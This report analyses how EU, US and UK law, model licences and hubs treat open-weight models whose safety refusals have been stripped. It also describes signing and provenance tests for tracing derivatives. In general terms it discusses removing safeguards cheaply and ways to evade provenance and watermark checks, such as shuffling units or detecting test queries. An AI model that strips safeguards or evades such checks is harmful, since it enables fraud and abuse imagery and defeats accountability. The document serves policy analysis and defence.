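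To qualify for that exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute them without payment. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires special permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. But the Commission lets developers keep the exemption if they place proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

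The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as the chatbot in the example. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the risk. That implies the developer should foresee smaller modifications, including removing refusals, which takes little computation. This may be the Act's most useful rule for stripped models, because it applies to a known company that can still decide not to publish the weights.

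### Judging a change by its effects

Computing power is a poor measure of how stripping affects a model. Stripping makes a model far more likely to comply with unsafe requests, even though it doesn't require trillions of tokens.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for new or increased risks. They also want the original and modified models tested together, so that a tester can give both the same request and see which one causes the problem. This is easy with a stripped derivative because the official release is usually still available. But the consequence scan would have to be enough on its own to bring a modifier under the rules, because hobbyists would still escape them if modifiers also had to exceed a compute threshold anywhere near the present one.

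The best argument for the Commission's test is that modifiers can work out before they start whether it covers them. With a behavioural test they would find out only afterwards, and the result may depend on the choice of prompts and judge. A behavioural test could also catch people who never meant to weaken a model's safeguards. *SafeGene* found that ordinary further training can weaken refusals, so a strict test might turn a researcher adapting a model to medical notes into a regulated provider. A threshold set well above that accidental loss would spare most such people and still catch many stripped models.

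A court could adopt a behavioural test without new legislation, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Someone could argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing power it takes. The Commission's position on safeguards makes that argument harder. The Commission does not let developers avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to their safeguards, because the category depends on what a model can do. By the same logic, removing the safeguards does not change the model's category.

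Changing the test for who counts as a provider would also achieve little unless the duties changed. Under the current duties, a hobbyist who counted as the provider of an ordinary open-source model would have to write a copyright policy. A duty to label the model as stripped, or to keep it off public hubs if it has dangerous skills, would do more, though enforcing it would still require finding the hobbyist.

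### Renaming or repurposing a high-risk system

The AI Act is stricter with companies that rebrand or alter "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. It must manage the system's risks, document and test it, and make sure people can oversee it. The original provider has to cooperate, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use.

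Whether this rule applies depends on what the finished product is for. It does not apply if the app company sells its stripped chatbot for role-play. If the company sells the same chatbot as a tool for choosing which job applicants to interview, it takes on the full set of duties. It will struggle to meet them because it does not know the hobbyist or the repackager and has no test results from either. The hobbyist and the repackager have no duties under Article 25, because a bare model is not a high-risk system. Article 25 also does not cover the renamed models that some paid role-play services offer.

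The rule also has no practical effect yet. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by existing product laws.

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies offering systems that generate text, images or sound, including ordinary apps, must already mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. For systems on the market before August 2026, the grace period ended on 2 December. The marks help people recognise synthetic material, but they don't identify the model that produced it or show whether anyone has altered that model.

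### The ban on nudification systems

On 2 December 2026 the EU also began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains the final wording. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

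A supplier breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company therefore cannot defend an unfiltered image editor by saying that it never meant anyone to undress people with it. Hugging Face's rule on hacking has no equivalent provision.

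The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A supplier must also respond to misuse it notices or is told about. What counts as a reasonable response depends partly on how the supplier released the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases. This makes sense because a company can quickly add a filter to a website it runs, but once it has published a model's weights, it can only fix the next version.

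| System | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A website that advertises undressing people | Banned because of its purpose |
| A general image editor that undresses people on a plain request and has no filter | Banned because of its missing safeguards |
| An editor with good safeguards that a user can defeat only by significantly altering the model | Allowed |
| A tool for sexual images that reliably collects and proves the subject's consent | Allowed |
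| A tool that makes only cartoonish nudes of adults | Outside the ban |

For developers of open-weight image models, the third row leaves open whether removing a model's safeguards counts as a "significant" technical alteration, given how little effort it takes. If it does, the original developer has complied, and enforcement should target whoever removed the safeguards. If it doesn't, almost any capable open-weight image model might be illegal in the EU. Legislators probably did not intend that, since the preamble anticipates open-source releases and rules out any bar on developing image generation itself.

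It is also doubtful that the ban on use covers private individuals, because it applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish commentary critical of the ban, argues that undressing someone on a home computer directly breaches it, but expects national criminal law to deal with most such cases. The second claim is safer. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that a 2024 EU directive already requires member states to criminalise making sexually explicit fakes of people and then releasing them to the public, though this requirement would not cover a fake that stays on its maker's computer.

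The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky notes, it is whichever is lower. An app company with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most:

€1,000,000 × 7% = €70,000

That could still put a small company out of business. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court.

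Most stripped models produce text, so the ban on intimate images hardly applies to them. The ban does not change how the AI Act treats a chatbot that will write a script for defrauding pensioners.

### Whether the ban covers a hub

The ban applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. Under the Act's preamble, a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A Hugging Face Space, which is a browser demo, has an interface and fits the definition of a system. A file of weights probably doesn't, even if it is the main part of a nudification tool.

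Alexandersson's commentary shows how unsettled this is. Alexandersson doubts whether the ban covers the distribution of weights, but concludes that uploading an add-on file made for undressing people is illegal. The add-on's purpose makes its maker's intention clear. The uploader still has a decent defence, because the ban applies to a "system" and the file does nothing until someone loads it into other software. A court that accepted this defence would leave much of the trade in such files outside the ban, so the Commission has good reason to address it. On 2 December the Commission published draft guidelines on the ban, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

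Hugging Face has a further defence for both files and demos. Placing something on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the person who uploads a model to a repository as its provider, not the company that hosts the repository. By the same reasoning, whoever publishes a Space is responsible for it. That argument is weaker for demos that run on Hugging Face's processors, because the company then supplies part of the working system, but no court has yet considered the point.

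In the AI Forensics audit, most of the models tested undressed a woman on a single plain request, which is strong evidence that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. Few of the demos had any filter. Unfiltered demos that serve European users and haven't changed since the audit are probably illegal if their creators supply them as part of a business. A hobbyist who runs one for fun might still not be breaking the law, because the Act's definition of supply requires a commercial activity.

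### What a hub must do after a complaint

Even if the AI Act doesn't bind a hub directly, the Digital Services Act can oblige it to act. That law defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, in itself or through its connection with an activity, so a file of weights can qualify. If supplying a particular model or demo is illegal, a hub that leaves that model or demo online after receiving a sufficiently precise complaint can lose its protection from liability.

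No EU law makes it illegal to publish a typical stripped chatbot, so a complaint that one answers harmful questions does not oblige Hugging Face to do anything. The company may still delete the model under its own rules, but it must then give the uploader its reasons.

Platforms have stricter duties toward users who frequently upload manifestly illegal content. They must warn these users and then suspend them for a reasonable time. Hugging Face left the accounts of several prolific uploaders open after removing their models of real people. Today it might have to suspend them, depending on whether such models are "manifestly" illegal. A model advertised as a way to undress a named woman may be, but it is much harder to classify one that only reproduces her face.

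Two of the stronger duties on shopping sites are unlikely to help. The rules on identifying traders cover platforms where consumers buy from businesses, so they don't apply to hobbyists who give files away. The duty to assess and reduce risks across a whole service, which the Commission used against Temu, applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face had a little over 18 million users worldwide in September, according to Nvidia. The legal count also includes visitors without accounts, but the company is probably still below the threshold.

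On the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps under the Digital Services Act. It did not announce a request to any model hub. Starting with the app stores is reasonable, since the Commission considers them the main way people get these apps. But removing an app does not remove the model behind it, which another developer can build into a new app.

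### Who pays for an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk or runs it on a server. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

| Person | Likely position under the directive |
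|---|---|
| Hobbyist who posts a free, open-source model | Exempt if this is not part of a business |
| Repackager who charges for copies | Could count as a manufacturer |
| Hub that offers free downloads | Usually not liable |
| Company that sells an app | Liable as manufacturer, including for a free model inside the app |

Under the rule in the last row, people can claim compensation for defects in a free model from a company that builds it into a commercial product, while the exemption protects the person who gave the model away. This gives app makers a reason to test what they download, much as American defence contractors have to check their chips. The hub is usually not liable, because a marketplace becomes liable only in limited circumstances, such as when shoppers could reasonably think that it supplied the product itself.

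Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it again can become its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the directive, and vice versa. A single definition would be simpler for companies, but the Commission's compute threshold should not be used for both, because it would excuse nearly everyone who strips a model's safeguards for profit.

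The directive's own definition fits the stripping of safeguards better. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change counts as a substantial modification if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type and increases the risk, and if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. OpenAI trained hostile versions of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it, so a company that stripped that model could argue that OpenAI had foreseen the change. A developer's careful risk assessment could therefore make it harder to hold the modifier responsible.

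The directive also leaves out much of the harm stripped models are likely to do. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not money lost to a swindler. The defrauded pensioner would have to sue under national law, and first have to find out which model the swindler used. A child injured after an AI toy told them where to find the matches would have a much better claim.

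### American and British law

The US federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim must identify an image, so a woman who finds a model designed to imitate her, but no images made with it, has nothing to report under this law.

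California is stricter about the businesses that support these services. A law signed in October 2025 lets people sue companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate, and a company that keeps supplying one after receiving evidence about it may be presumed to know. A hub that lent processors to such a demo after a specific complaint could be liable, though it would probably invoke Section 230.

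California's main law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it does not cover hobbyists. The original training of the chatbot in the example took less than a hundredth of that. Developers above the threshold must report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law does not stop anyone from altering a model they have released.

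Britain has gone further by targeting the tool itself. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The offence covers any program or electronic information made or adapted for this purpose. That would include a bare file of weights or an add-on, so an uploader could not rely on the distinction between a model and a system. The offence also doesn't require commercial activity, so a hobbyist could not use giving the file away for free as a defence.

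The offence still depends on what the maker adapted the model to do. If someone removed the safeguards from a general-purpose image model for other reasons, the model might fall outside the offence even if it can produce abuse images. Prosecutors would have to rely on evidence such as the training data, the file's description or the maker's messages.

In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers, including developers and child protection groups, check whether models can produce such images, because doing so could otherwise be a crime.

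A 2025 British law makes it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, whether or not anyone shares it. This covers people who make deepfakes on a home computer, whom the EU's ban probably misses. In December 2025 the government also announced plans to make it illegal to create or supply nudification tools.

### What model licences forbid

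A developer can also restrict derivatives through the model's licence, but most publish under permissive licences instead. The two best known, MIT and Apache 2.0, don't ban removing refusals. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0 and, in a short usage policy, essentially asks users to obey the law, so stripping the model's safeguards does not in itself break its terms.

Other developers have been more restrictive. Meta's Llama licences forbid a long list of harmful uses and require anyone with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The second condition alone disqualifies Llama from the AI Act's open-source exemption. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models went further and banned attempts to get round safety filters. Several licences for image models require anyone who distributes a derivative to include the same restrictions.

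Developers seem to do little to enforce these licence terms. Stripped versions of Llama and Gemma have circulated openly for years, and no developer is known to have sued anyone for stripping an open-weight model. Some paid services run on a model whose licence restricts commercial use.

Suing would be expensive for the developer and might fail. The person who stripped the model is often anonymous and has earned nothing from it. Copyright also may not protect weights. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on the licence as a contract, and someone who got the file from a repackager may never have agreed to it. The developer also has a commercial reason not to sue, since it published the weights to encourage people to build on them.

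The paid services are a more practical target, and a developer that threatened to sue could probably get some of them to switch models. A developer could also ask a hub to delete derivatives that break the developer's licence, which would take little more than an email. If the hub wanted proof that the developer owned the weights, the same uncertainty about copyright would arise.

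## Signing model files and testing where a model came from

A company building an app wants to know that the model file it downloaded is the official release. Digital signatures solve this problem almost completely, as long as the developer signed the release. They don't help much when a developer asks a hub to delete a derivative and may have to show that the file came from its model, because any alteration breaks the signature. Researchers have therefore built tests that look for traces of the original model in a derivative's weights or answers.

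### How a developer signs a model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. A release usually contains several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all of them. It works like this:

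1. The developer's software calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of every file.
2. It puts the fingerprints in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the developer has.
4. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.
5. The downloader's software checks the signature with the developer's public key, recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the list.

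The check fails if any listed file has changed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, notes that software can fingerprint many files at once or split a very large file into pieces, and that someone who needs only some of the files can check those alone.

Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore, a signing system, can limit this damage by tying each signature to an online account and using short-lived certificates. Companies can also sign with the keys and certificates they already have.

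Adoption has started with hubs run by large companies. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google to build the format into Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes signing software designed to fit into Hugging Face too, but OpenSSF does not include that site in its examples of hubs that have adopted the format. NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face could change that. Signing would be harder there than in NVIDIA's own catalogue, where NVIDIA both publishes the models it signs and runs the site, because the signers on Hugging Face would include huge numbers of strangers.

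### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key approved this exact list of files and that the files haven't changed since, but not that the model is safe. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training and the data.

The signer's identity matters as much as the signature. The OpenSSF format accepts certificates that people issue to themselves, so anyone can sign. Whoever posted the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its page, including the malware, and the signature would have been valid. To catch the fake, a visitor's software would have had to require OpenAI's signature specifically.

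Makers of stripped models can also sign their files, and some have good reason to, because criminals have already uploaded malware under a known producer's name. People with that producer's public key could have spotted the fake. Signing would make stripped models safer for the people who download them, but no safer for anyone else. It would also link the files that a producer signs with the same key, which might help investigators, though a cautious producer could avoid this by using a new key for every upload.

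CoSAI exaggerates when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a company show that a tampered copy was not its work, but if the signed model is defective, the signature makes it easier to prove who released it.

An independent laboratory could also measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, then sign a statement that gives the result and the file's fingerprint. This would be like a UL mark that nobody could copy onto another product. The cryptography exists, but laboratories have no agreed safety test to run.

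### What compression does to a signature

Suppose a laboratory signs a release of three files. A repackager compresses the weights and packs everything into the single-file format that Ollama uses. The new file's fingerprint matches none of the three on the laboratory's list, so the signature no longer applies. The check fails for an honestly compressed copy just as it does for one that someone has stripped of its safeguards or infected.

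CoSAI's answer is that everyone who changes a model should sign the result and record what they made it from. Each signed statement then covers one step:

| Step | Who signs | What the statement establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | The laboratory | The laboratory published these files | Whether the model is safe |
| Compressed copy | The repackager | The repackager published this file and named its source | Whether the named source is the real one |
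| Safety test | The tester | The tester reported this result for this exact file | Whether the test was any good |

The repackager's statement is the weak point. If it is found to be false, CoSAI expects people to stop trusting the signer. That hurts a company with a reputation to protect, but a repackager using an invented name can create another key in minutes.

### Missing and false family trees

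Most models lack even an unsigned statement of their origin. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in the gaps by hand.

Uploaders who don't name a parent model usually aren't being dishonest, since many simply skip the form. Makers of openly stripped models may name the original more often than most, because its name attracts downloads. But some developers have passed off other people's work as their own. In June 2024, it emerged that the makers of Llama3-V had substantially copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

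Other cases remain disputed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argues that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE appears to derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. For each layer of a model, the paper measures how widely the weights vary in the part that relates words to one another, then compares these profiles between models. The two models' profiles had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis later disappeared from its public page. No neutral party was able to repeat the analysis during the dispute.

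The correlation is suspicious, but it doesn't prove where the model came from. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested a similar measure and found that the scores of independent models overlapped considerably with those of different-sized models from one series.

A model's stated family tree is therefore self-declared, like the CE mark on a charger. A signature would show who declared it but not whether it is true.

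### Tests that compare weights

If both models' weights are available, the best evidence comes from how training begins. A developer fills a new model with random numbers, which largely determine what each of its internal units will do after training. The order of the units within a layer doesn't affect the model's answers, so unit 5 in one model would resemble unit 5 in a separately trained model only by chance, whereas a derivative generally keeps the original's units in the same positions.

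Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, present a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions, and calculates the exact probability that two independent models would line up so well by chance.

The researchers tested their method on 21 models with the same design, or 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, and for each one the probability of such a match between unrelated models was too small for ordinary software to represent. It also recognised a derivative of Meta's Llama 2 that had been retrained on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount used for the original. That exceeds the one-third threshold at which the European Commission starts to treat whoever modifies a model as a new provider,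 so a model could legally count as new and still be recognisable.

The test also did not wrongly flag two models as related when the researchers had trained them on the same data but with different random starting numbers.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the exact test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that first matches up the two models' units. It no longer gives an exact probability, but it separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones. It still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers of a derivative with newly trained ones, one at a time.

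Neither version of the test can show whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. If two companies separately adapt Llama 2, the test finds that their models are related but not that both came from Meta. The test also classifies a model trained only on another model's answers as independent, because that model starts from its own random numbers.

Chen and colleagues studied how closely models are related, using more than 110 pairs of models. They calculated the overall size of the weights in each layer and compared these profiles between models. This separated independent models, models from one series, and models built on the same base more clearly than three earlier methods did. Another measure detected differences in post-training between models with the same base. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language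 Models* (2026) also compares weights without running either model, but it examines only one of the parts of each layer that Chen and colleagues used.

Bin Adil and Aamir made such methods quick enough for everyday use. Their program reads about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and a scan takes about two minutes on a laptop. It compares the model with a library of 37 well-known base models. It can also read compressed copies, which the signature on the original release does not cover. A compressed Mistral model had a similarity score of 0.998 with its original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

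In a test on 15 real models, the program found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and it made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. That is encouraging but not enough to accuse anyone, because the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 2.8%. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst possible mistake, so the program reports doubtful cases as unresolved.

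### Tests that compare answers

An investigator who can only send a model questions has to judge its origin from its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its supposed parent the same unfinished sentences and count how often both choose the same next word. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers give the same sentences to a set of control models. The test links the suspect to the supposed parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any of the controls.

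Suppose that on 1,000 prompts a suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 62% and with the closest unrelated model on 50%. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives:

Average agreement: (620 + 500) ÷ 2,000 = 56%

Standard error: √(0.56 × 0.44 × 2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0222

z = (0.62 − 0.50) ÷ 0.0222 ≈ 5.4

A z of 5.4 means the gap is 5.4 times the typical random variation. If the suspect were no closer to the supposed parent than to the control, a gap this large would occur about once in 30 million tries. With ten controls, the strictest threshold in the procedure is one in 200, so this result passes easily. The formula treats the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of prompts, but both come from the same 1,000 prompts. A test that allowed for this would still give a z of at least 4.

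The investigator can conclude that the suspect model resembles the supposed parent more than it resembles any of the controls, and that the choice of prompts doesn't explain the difference. This doesn't mean the odds of descent are 30 million to one, because the calculation covers only luck in the choice of prompts and doesn't test whether the investigator chose the right controls.

Nikolić and colleagues found that two separately pre-trained versions of a model called Pythia agreed on 62% of prompts, while the average pair of models agreed on 33%. An investigator comparing the two versions without a close relative among the controls could easily mistake one for a derivative of the other. Controls should therefore include models from the same developer and models trained on similar data. If the weights are available, a weight test is a much better way to resolve the doubt.

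The number of controls matters as well. With only four, chosen at random, just 55% of the test's positive results were correct on one set of models, and fewer than 10% on a more varied set. With the full sets of controls and 1,000 prompts, the results were much better:

| Models tested | Positive results that were correct | Derivatives found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 billion weights | 99% | 86% |
| Under 1 billion weights | 94% | 68% |

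Testing with more prompts finds more derivatives but also produces more false matches. If a suspect agrees with one model on 52% of prompts and with another on 50%, z is about 0.9 with 1,000 prompts and 2.8 with 10,000. The same two-point difference becomes statistically significant, even if it comes only from similar training data.

Heavy retraining has the opposite effect, because it makes a derivative's answers less like its parent's. Even with 3,000 prompts, the true parent was the closest match in only 93% of cases in the first set of models and 89% in the second.

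Prompting models in different formats can also hide that they are related. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared several tests by how often a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, where 50% is no better than guessing. For the next-word test, this figure was 98.8% when every model received plain text, but 55.6% when each model received its recommended format, which was plain text for some and a chat for others.

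Stemma, the researchers' own method, uses 40 multiple-choice questions to which the supposed parent consistently gives wrong answers that unrelated models rarely give. Shared mistakes suggest that two models are related, much as two students who make the same unusual mistakes in an exam arouse suspicion. On 770 pairs of models, including merged and compressed ones, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

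Stemma assumes that nobody is trying to cheat. Its questions come from a public exam set, so a developer could train a model to answer them differently. Its creators warn against using it as the only basis for enforcement, and the same caution makes sense for all the answer tests.

### Merged models and planted marks

A merged model has several parents, so naming only one can be misleading. Bin Adil and Aamir's program can often work out the proportions, because merging usually amounts to averaging the parents' weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one parent, 0.4 in the other and 0.25 in the merged model, the merged model is 75% the first parent and 25% the second. The program does this for about half a million weights at once. For one merge with a published recipe, it came within 0.011 of the true proportions.

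The method is much less reliable if the model was retrained after the merge. On the program's scale, an exact merge scores close to 1 and a merge with later retraining scores about 0.4, but an unmerged model can score 0.25. The cut-off is 0.30, which leaves little room for error. The method also doesn't work if the merge changed the number of layers.

A developer can prepare for such disputes by planting a mark in the model before release, for instance by training it to give a secret answer to a secret question. Merging the model with others can weaken the mark. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) found that several earlier kinds of mark degraded sharply in some merges, but its own remained readable in every merge tested. Planted marks can't help with models already released without them.

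*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a way to test whether one model derives from another without planting a marker in the original. Models retain the last examples in their training better than the first, so what a derivative retains should reflect the order of the original's training data. But only someone who knows that order, usually the developer, can run the test.

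None of these methods shows that a model's safeguards have been removed, because harmless adaptations also give a positive result. Someone still has to test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Watermarks in what a model writes

A watermark is a way to test whether a particular model wrote a text. The program that picks each word from the model's suggestions slightly favours some words according to a secret pattern. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key to the pattern can detect it in a long enough passage.

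Zhu and colleagues point out that this kind of watermark does not work for open-weight models. The program that picks the words adds the pattern, and people who download a model run their own copy of that program, so they can leave the watermark out.

Developers can instead train a model to produce the pattern, so that every downloaded copy does so. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn this but that further training removes it. An unmodified copy might therefore still mark its output, but a retrained one probably would not. Investigators shouldn't expect a fraudulent email from a stripped model to carry a mark, so the absence of one does not show that a person wrote the email.

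### Who would run the checks

Hubs are well placed to check signatures. CoSAI suggests they do so between upload and download, and reject models with invalid signatures or with files that are not on the signed list. These checks would catch tampering but not a stripped model with a valid signature.

A hub could also compare weights itself. If every model took two minutes, scanning three million would take 100,000 hours, or about six weeks on 100 computers. A hub that had found one stripped model and wanted to find its copies could use the results to identify models in the same family, then test only those for refusals.

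Apps that run models on a user's own computer can check a model file's signature just before loading it. CoSAI recommends checking then because someone could have altered the file after the download. An app could show the signer's name and warn about unsigned files. This would protect people who want an official release but have mistakenly downloaded something else, though it would not stop anyone who wants a stripped model.

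App stores have a harder job, because many apps send requests to a model on a distant server. A store could require the developer to name the model, then question the app and check whether its answers match that model's. Stemma needs only 160 queries, asking each of its 40 questions in four different orders. In tests with changed instructions and settings, it still found 93.5% of the matches, with the same 1% rate of false alarms. But an app that only plays a character may refuse to answer exam questions, and a dishonest developer could detect the test and send those questions to a different model.

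Corporate buyers have the strongest reason to check models and can most easily enforce the result. A company can set its servers to load only models signed by approved developers, and can require suppliers by contract to sign every altered copy. European pharmacists scan medicine packs because the law requires it, and a company can similarly require its own staff to check models.

Many models still have no signature, so a company with such a rule may want one that doesn't qualify. The company can download the file from the developer's official page, run its own safety tests and sign the approved copy with its own key. Its servers can then reject any later version until someone has tested and signed that one too.
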